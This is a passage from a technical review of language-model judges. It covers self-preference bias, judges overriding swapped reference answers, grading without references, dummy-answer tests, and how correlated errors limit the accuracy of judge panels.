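The 86% still doesn't show that Qwen was favouring itself. A question that a model gets wrong is usually one that it finds difficult, so it may judge any answer to it badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the missing control in January 2026. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer the same. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, the bias is the average of

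$$s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

The table gives some of their results. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, "wrong" means that a group of other models judged the answer to be worse.

| Judge model | Task | Votes for its own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
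| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |

On QuALITY, two of the three judges supported their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own, but most of its 35.3% was ordinary error. The control also reversed the best-known result on news summaries, with GPT-4 supporting its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

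Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control. That figure is close to a plain average over all their experiments except those on news summaries. In such an average, negative excesses for some judges offset positive ones for others, which obscures the large bias that remains for some models. Both 70B-class judges in the table still show an excess of about 20 points on MMLU, though these results come from only 58 and 50 questions.

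A judge convinced that C is right would support its own C over another model's D without favouring itself. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where both models had chosen the same wrong option. They report consistent results with wider margins of error, so judges repeating their own mistakes doesn't seem to explain the whole excess.

### Open-ended answers

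For questions with no single right answer, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured quality by the majority verdict of three other models, which they call the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get in the gold judgments. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, below the 54.5% it got in the gold judgments, so by this measure it did not favour itself. Comparing its verdicts only with Llama's would have suggested that it did, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0%.

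The gold judgments agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so they are only a rough guide. The score also does not distinguish bias from incompetence. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win about 8% of the time, guessing alone produces a score of 42. The control by Roytburg and colleagues supports this reading, since the same small model voted for its own inferior answers at almost the same rate as for other models' inferior answers.

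Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had scores much closer to zero, and recommended using these models as judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues found the worst behaviour in large models, but only on questions that those models had got wrong. Large models get few questions wrong, so these cases hardly affect an average over all pairs.

In April 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality between the answers being compared. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a ten-point scale to score 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer regardless of which answer was shown first, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer when other models had written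 both.

| Judge model | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly disfavoured them. A strong judge can therefore score its own answers too low, which would also distort a ranking.

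The baseline that Yang and colleagues designed to remove general preferences for style or length can't fully remove them. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that favours long answers and writes the longest ones will therefore get a high score without recognising its own answers. The baseline for Kimi K2 Thinking implies that the model made the same choice in both orders on only about 22% of pairs, which puts its score close to the lowest possible value.

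The answers in each pair may also be less closely matched than their scores suggest. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed within a pair. Only two of the 100 requests were in the question-answering category, so the results provide little evidence about reading comprehension.

### Rewriting answers to hide the author

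If a judge favours its own style, changing the wording of its answer should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Kimi K2 picked the right answer over its own wrong one 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, and Mistral Small did so 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. The change also made some judges less likely to favour right answers, and DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy fell by 2.8%.

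A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in its own style, it chose its own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style to indicate the author, the judge apparently picked the answer it believed to be right, and so repeated its original mistake.

Mahbub and Feng then swapped the reasons attached to the two options to put belief and style in conflict. The three larger models chose the other model's correct option more often when it came with a reason they had written themselves. Style therefore had some effect independent of belief, at least in those models.

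Chen, Wang and colleagues had better results from rewriting both answers in a common style. When DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The answers were open-ended, and style probably matters more for such answers than when one option is plainly wrong.

Other remedies change the judge's task instead of the text. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias of the most affected judges by 31.5% on average. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found inconsistent effects, including increased self-preference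 in Qwen models.

### True and false author labels

An author label is the only cue that researchers can change without changing the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested labels on material with no writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

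Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this advantage came from differences in the selections and in the judges' strictness. Adjusting for both reduced it to 0.18 points, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

For the labelled test, the researchers matched each judge's own selections with others it had scored about equally. They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points relative to the other label. True authorship made no significant difference, but the matching had largely ensured that, so the evidence against a hidden preference comes from the unlabelled test.

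All ten judges scored selections higher when the label named them as the author than when it named another model. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other model's label. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the other model, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for itself. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

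Leaving the author out of the prompt takes no extra work and removes this effect, whereas rewriting an answer risks changing its meaning. Chae and colleagues haven't tested author labels on questions with verifiable answers, so it's unclear whether a label could change a judge's verdict on "29 April" when the reference answer is "30 April".

### When a reference answer protects

A reference answer mainly keeps a judge from repeating its own mistakes. A judge that misread the passage when answering the question doesn't need to read it correctly when grading, because the prompt contains the right answer. This works best when the reference is correct and short, and when the judge has to do little more than check whether two names or numbers match.

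A reference answer does not protect against self-preference if the judge overrides it with its own knowledge, as GPT-3.5 may have done in EVOUNA. If a model answers wrongly because of a false belief, the same belief may lead it to accept that answer as a judge, despite the reference. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B was so often the only judge to accept its own answers, although general leniency would produce the same pattern.

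A judge has more room to favour its own answers when the reference answer is unclear. For example, if the reference lists three professions and the answer gives only one, the judge has to decide how much the omission matters. These studies did not test whether judges are more lenient with their own answers in such cases. A reference written by the judge model would be worse still, because any mistake the model made in it could be treated as the correct answer.

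When judges check long answers against a document, they can favour their own. The judges in FACTS Grounding rated their own responses slightly higher. The safest choice for this task is a judge that isn't one of the models being tested. This removes the judge's preference for its own style, but the judge can still share a false belief with the model that wrote the answer. A panel of judges from different companies has the same problem.

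## Experiments that change the reference or the answer

A judge model can override a correct reference answer because of something false it learned in training. Accurate information can also cause errors, because a reading-comprehension passage may be fictional, out of date or deliberately edited to contain false statements. A judge that relies on what it learned in training may then reject an answer that fits the passage but is factually wrong, even if the answer repeats the reference word for word. Ordinary agreement figures rarely reveal this problem, since the reference usually matches what the judge learned.

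### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by deliberately giving judges wrong references. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: NQ-open, PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (questions whose answers may change over time).

For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. For a random swap, the researchers replaced this answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, such as Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, they used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, Jens Lehmann. They kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

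They also generated an answer in full sentences to match each reference, which gives four pairings:

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | Buffon | correct |
| Buffon (original) | Lehmann | incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Lehmann | correct |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Buffon | incorrect |

Thirteen judges graded the answers with the SimpleQA prompt, which defines a correct answer as one that contains the reference. A judge's accuracy with swapped references is the average of the share of matching answers it accepts and the share of true answers it rejects. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for eight of the judges on SciQ with random swaps.

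| Judge model | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
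| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |

(The last two columns come from a separate table in the paper, which differs slightly from the main one for the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B.)

The two rates show that GPT-4o's 49.8% reflects a systematic pattern rather than guessing. GPT-4o came close to behaving like a judge that accepts an answer only if it both matches the reference and is true. When the reference is false, such a judge rejects both answers and gets half the verdicts right. The small reasoning version of Qwen 3 was nearer to a judge that accepts an answer if it either matches the reference or is true, which would accept both answers and also score 50%. A judge that ignored the reference and went only by what is true would score zero. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored about 35%, between that and the 50% of the other two patterns.

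These tendencies would distort a test with counterfactual passages. A judge like GPT-4o would penalise models that read the passage correctly, while one like the small Qwen model would give credit to models that ignored the passage and answered from memory.

Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than random swaps did. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and from 96.9% to 83.9% on NQ-open. Random swaps often make the reference absurd as well as false, and judges may be reacting to both. Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute the large falls on SciQ to the judges' firm knowledge of science. Another possible cause is that many SciQ answers are ordinary nouns, such as "volcanoes". The answer-type labels don't distinguish between these nouns, so a random swap could insert almost any of them. On PopQA, where a swapped name is still the right type of answer to a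 "who" question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 70.9% with random swaps.

A plausible swap is therefore the better guide to what would happen with an edited passage. On NQ-open, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the answers that matched a plausible swap and 3.4% of the true answers that contradicted it. Suppose an answering model follows the edited passage on 80% of questions and answers from memory on the rest. Its score should be 80%, but at those rates GPT-4o would report

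$$0.8 \times 71.2 + 0.2 \times 3.4 = 57.6\%.$$

GPT-5's rates were 99.6% and 3.0%, which would give 80.3%.

### Evidence that beliefs are the cause

To test whether the judges' beliefs caused the failures, Lee, Hwang and colleagues picked questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-open, the fall in accuracy almost vanished. The researchers conclude that judges can follow a reference reliably when it agrees with their beliefs.

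This result is hard to interpret. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that relied on its beliefs over the reference should have done worse with the original than with its own answer. A gap near zero means it did about equally well with both. The judges' beliefs may have been weak on these questions, or the disagreements minor. In one example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

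Two other comparisons fit the belief explanation better. Judges failed more often when the researchers swapped in a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when they swapped in an obscure one. They failed less often on questions whose answers change quickly than on questions about permanent facts. The second result is mildly reassuring for old passages, because judges follow the reference most often on the facts most likely to be out of date.

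The most direct evidence comes from GPT-4o's written reasoning. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, both the swapped reference and the answer named Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the enemy should be Shere Khan, and it marked the answer incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict without reasoning and the wrong one with it, and in all 50 it had explicitly overridden the reference.

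### What prompt changes achieved

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when they swapped the reference.

| Prompt | NQ-open, random | NQ-open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Graded examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
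| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Only a direct instruction to ignore outside knowledge helped in every column, and even then most of the problem remained. Reasoning helped with plausible references but made the problem worse with random ones on three of the four datasets. On SciQ, a fall of 66.2 points leaves an accuracy of at most 33.8%, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

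The short prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues produced falls of 74.3 and 44.0 points on SciQ, but it allows the judge to use its own knowledge, as GPT-4o did. The SimpleQA prompt gives the judge much less latitude to do so.

### Model size and the GPT-5 result

Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that the weakness persists in larger models and call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their figures support this for models that reply without reasoning first. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell by 42.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 49.3 for the 32B model and 57.6 for the 72B.

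GPT-5 is a clear exception. Its largest fall in any of the eight tests was 2.8 points. On SciQ, it made most of its remaining errors by accepting true answers in spite of the reference, the opposite of GPT-4o's usual mistake. The weakness can't be fundamental to language models as judges, since one of the thirteen almost entirely avoids it, but it is serious for anyone still using GPT-4o.

Training a model to reason probably explains part of the improvement, since the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B fell by 13.8 points and the ordinary version by 49.3. But this training isn't enough by itself, because the 4B reasoning version still fell by 40.0 points. Clearly, prompting GPT-4o to reason didn't have the same effect. GPT-5 is the only judge of its capability in the study, so it's hard to say how much of its success comes from reasoning and how much from general ability or better instruction-following.

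None of these tests gave the judge a passage, so they don't cover the case most relevant to reading comprehension. A judge given an edited article in which Lehmann wins the award might follow the reference much more often, because the article supports it. It might also treat the article as mistaken. Conflicts between the passage and what the judge learned in training should be rare for most fiction, because the judge is unlikely to have learned much about the characters in a new novel. They are more likely with alternative histories, old encyclopedia articles and passages that researchers have altered to check whether a model is reading them.

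### Removing the reference

A judge given neither a reference nor a passage can rely only on its own knowledge. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) recorded early cases where this failed in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*. They had GPT-4 grade answers by Meta's LLaMA to questions from Natural Questions, apparently without the references, and found 18 of 100 verdicts wrong.

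In one case, the question was what the first earthquake early warning system was called, and the reference answer was the Mexican Seismic Alert System. GPT-4 accepted LLaMA's answer, "ShakeAlert", although GPT-4's own answer was "P-wave alarm system", so it can't have been simply comparing LLaMA's answer with its own.

The other case is less convincing. Asked when production of two-dollar bills stopped, LLaMA answered "1966". GPT-4 rejected this and the human grader accepted it. Bai and colleagues blame GPT-4's poor knowledge of the subject, but GPT-4's own answer was that the bills had never been officially discontinued. That agrees with the recorded reference, which describes the bill as a current denomination. The question's assumption that production stopped is doubtful, and the human grader may have made the mistake.

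To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4 write the questions, so that it would know the answers. Experts checked its answers to 100 of these questions and found them all correct. But the questions were easy. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of them and the much smaller Vicuna 13B on 96.5%, which leaves almost no room to tell good models apart.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes grading without a reference as answering the question again: the judge accepts an answer if it agrees with what the judge would have concluded. A simple version of this idea shows what follows. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, and the judge finds the right one with probability $c$ and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones. It then accepts a right answer with probability $c$ and any given wrong answer with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. Youden's $J$ is therefore

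$$J = c - \frac{1-c}{k-1} = \frac{kc-1}{k-1}.$$

With four options, a judge that can answer 70% of the questions has a $J$ of 0.6, and one that can only guess has a $J$ of zero. These figures assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, which is optimistic because language models often make the same mistakes. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. References written by experts largely solved the problem.

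*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) shows how poorly a model can judge answers to hard questions, in this case about solar cells, when it has no reference answer. With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 99.4% of answers and Qwen 3 14B on 88.4%. Without it, Qwen accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and 48.4% of all answers, though only about 20% were right. These figures imply that it accepted only about 59% of the right answers, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Most reading-comprehension questions are much easier than these, and a judge with the passage can look up the answer.

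Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency towards wrong answers in three languages. Giving a judge a reference answer reversed up to 85% of its verdicts, and in a sample with human grades, the changes generally brought its verdicts closer to those grades. They recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using it without references.

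Giving a judge the relevant knowledge makes up for much of the accuracy it loses without a reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports one test in which a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the knowledge needed to check the answer and 0.919 with only the reference. Part of the reference's advantage was automatic, because the correct answers in this test repeated it. When the judge had both the knowledge and the reference, its accuracy fell slightly, to about 0.90. Ho and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added the passage to a prompt that already contained the reference.

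The same paper warns that a reference can do harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. In a test on summaries, judges given a reference summary wrongly flagged more sentences as errors, but the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

### Correct answers that the reference omits

A judge that follows its reference closely will reject any correct answer that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimated how often this happens in EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues' collection of graded answers. Two people looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third settled disagreements. About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were wrong. These labelling errors therefore make most models look worse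 than they are.

The researchers' grader, FactForm, lets a judge use outside facts, but only after it has checked the reference. It works in three steps:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using the question alone and writes a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer, so the answer can't influence which facts it finds.
2. The judge fills in a fixed form. It records whether the answer commits to something, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the judge itself believes it, and whether it contains a serious error.
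3. A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1.

An answer that matches a reference gets 1. An answer that doesn't match gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note does neither, the score depends on the judge's own belief, and a "correct" verdict gets 0.75. A serious error cuts the score to a quarter. The program then mixes in the judge's own estimate that the answer is right, with a weight of 10%.

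The table compares FactForm with three other graders on the labelled answers. Balanced error is the average of the two columns before it, apart from rounding.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average points lost on right answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| Yes-or-no judge with references | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
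| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejects far fewer right answers than the ordinary judge but is more lenient with wrong ones. Its advantage comes entirely from the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA. On those marked correct, the yes-or-no judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Feng and colleagues accept that matching is hard to beat when references are complete and current. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer.

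Without the note of retrieved facts, FactForm's balanced error rose only to 0.087, still well below the ordinary judge's 0.112. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the judge consult its own knowledge at a controlled point, not from the note. All these results use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the ordinary judges'.

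This design makes sense for trivia, where the aim is to reward true answers, but it could misgrade answers about a counterfactual passage. If an answering model ignored the passage and gave the real-world answer, that answer would not match the reference, but it would get full marks because the Wikipedia note would support it. An answer that matched the reference could lose most of its score if the judge flagged it as a false statement. Writing the note from the passage instead of Wikipedia might solve both problems, but the researchers tested only general-knowledge questions.

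### Dummy answers

Researchers can also replace the answer with one whose grade is obvious, which tests a judge without any human grading. Thakur and colleagues ran four such tests on their trivia questions. In one, every answer was a reference copied word for word, so the judge should have accepted all of them. In the other three, the answer was always "Yes", always "Sure" or a repetition of the question, so the judge should have accepted none.

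The judges mostly marked a dummy answer wrong when it repeated the question, but they did worse when it was "Yes" or "Sure". Some also rejected answers identical to a reference. Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of the dummy answers, although it had agreed fairly well with people on real answers.

Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare a wrong but plausible author's name with the reference, but fails to identify the answer it should grade when that answer is just "Sure". It may then grade one of the references instead and mark it correct. They didn't test this explanation. General leniency could explain some of the result, since their estimates imply that Llama 2 70B accepted about a third of ordinary wrong answers too.

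The judges in this test date from 2024 or earlier. An exact-match check before the judge would prevent the errors on copied references, but it wouldn't stop a judge from accepting "Sure". A model that often gives empty replies like this could get an inflated score from such a judge, and a validation sample of normal answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

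## Tests of judge panels

In a judge panel, several models grade the same answer and a script combines their verdicts. If one judge accepts "Sure" as an answer, two others can outvote it, but the panel corrects a mistake only if most of its judges avoid it.

### Three small judges instead of GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies. Their panel consisted of Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each judge compared the answer with the reference and replied "True" or "False", and the majority verdict won. For chatbot answers, which the judges scored from 1 to 5, the researchers averaged the scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

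The table shows each judge's Cohen's kappa with human graders, who decided whether an answer contained the meaning of the reference. The answering models received ten retrieved Wikipedia excerpts in the first three tests and could search several times in the last two. Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions that need more than one search.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, several searches | Bamboogle |
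|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match ("contains" version) | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets where both graded, and on Natural Questions GPT-4 did worse than a substring test. The panel also beat its own best member on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but did worse on the other three tests. Its lead over Haiku on Natural Questions was 0.014, which amounts to about five answers if people accepted about half of the 688.

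The panel's best member was Haiku in three tests and Command R in two, while the panel itself never ranked below second. Someone who wants to use only the best judge needs human grades to identify it.

Verga and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human scores on the two tests that involved several searches. The differences between the panel's scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone, and a smaller spread distorts rankings less.

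On Bamboogle, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than the other judges did. General leniency can't explain this, because the most lenient judge would then have inflated every model's score the most. The judges may have favoured their own style or repeated their own mistakes. On a panel of three, a judge with either fault casts only one of the three votes.

The whole panel cost \$1.25 per million input tokens and \$4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost \$10 and \$30, or seven to eight times as much.

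### How much of the lead came from GPT-4's prompt

Verga and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4, the most capable judge, did so badly at what they call fuzzy string matching. They suspected that it was reasoning too much and bringing in outside knowledge, so they tried other prompts on Natural Questions. GPT-4's kappa was 0.627 with the standard prompt, which includes graded examples, 0.561 with the same examples presented as turns in a chat, and 0.518 without examples.

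The best prompt reached 0.725. It told GPT-4 not to overthink the task and to judge only whether an answer contained the meaning of the reference, not whether it was true in the real world. Small changes to the layout account for about 0.03 of the improvement.

They then gave this prompt to the other judges:

| Judge | Standard prompt | Prompt tuned for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
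| GPT-3.5 | 0.729 | 0.509 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.687 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.699 |

(The paper gives GPT-3.5's result with the standard prompt as 0.726 in one place and 0.729 in another.)

With the standard prompt, the panel led GPT-4 by 0.136. When each uses the prompt that suits it better, the lead falls to 0.038, so more than two thirds of the original lead came from GPT-4's prompt. When both use the tuned prompt, GPT-4 leads. The researchers had chosen the standard prompt for its average agreement with people across all the judges, which doesn't guarantee that it suits any particular judge. They report no similar tuning for TriviaQA or HotpotQA, where the panel led GPT-4 by 0.065 and 0.037.

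Haiku alone beat GPT-4 with either prompt, so the experiment is better evidence that a small model can match short answers than that three judges are needed. It also shows how a panel can fail. With the tuned prompt, GPT-3.5 and Command R outvoted Haiku often enough that the panel did much worse than Haiku alone.

### What voting does if errors are independent

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the votes are independent. Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority verdict 97.2% of the time ($3 \times 0.9^2 - 2 \times 0.9^3$).

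If the judges tend to err on the same answers, the gain is smaller. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, with each error recorded as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. If a single judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ judges' errors has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

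$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Three judges with an error correlation of $\rho = 0.7$ are equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.7)$, or 1.25, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is 1.43 here.

The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't by itself predict the majority's accuracy. A simple model can predict it. The model assumes that the judges share a single verdict on 70% of answers and vote independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.7. The table shows the results for three voting rules when each judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%.

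| Accept the answer if | Sensitivity, independent | Specificity, independent | Sensitivity, $\rho = 0.7$ | Specificity, $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one judge accepts | 100.0% | 61.4% | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| at least two accept | 99.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% | 87.7% |
| all three accept | 85.7% | 99.7% | 92.2% | 89.4% |

When judges' errors are independent, a majority vote removes more than half of the wrongful rejections and more than half of the wrongful acceptances. When the errors have a correlation of 0.7, it removes only about a quarter of the wrongful rejections and a fifth of the wrongful acceptances. Requiring all judges to agree before accepting an answer mostly makes the panel stricter. FACTS Grounding instead requires all judges to agree before disqualifying an answer as evasive, which makes its panel more lenient.

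### Repeated votes from one judge

The simplest panel is one model asked the same question several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang ran the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority verdict. They tested it on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges.

Errors in repeated runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax's models. By the formula, five votes from a Qwen judge are equivalent to votes from at most 1.05 independent judges, and five from a MiniMax judge to votes from at most 1.37. These figures measure how often one model repeats its own errors, not how closely two different Qwen models would agree.

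The smallest Qwen judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting, because even independent votes don't help a judge that is wrong more often than right. Across all the repeated-vote panels, which give more convincing evidence, predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 0.8 for predictions that included the measured correlation. Panels that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

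### Judges from different companies

Kohli (2026) measured this shortfall in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine judges from seven companies. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset of the same kind, the panel was right on 77.7% of pairs and its best member on 84.2%.

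Choosing judges from different companies barely lowered the correlation between them, which averaged 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same type of task and found that 32 judges counted as about two. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different errors improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

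Better judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compare 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. Five small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.20, but their majority was right on just 70.5% of pairs because the individual judges were poor.

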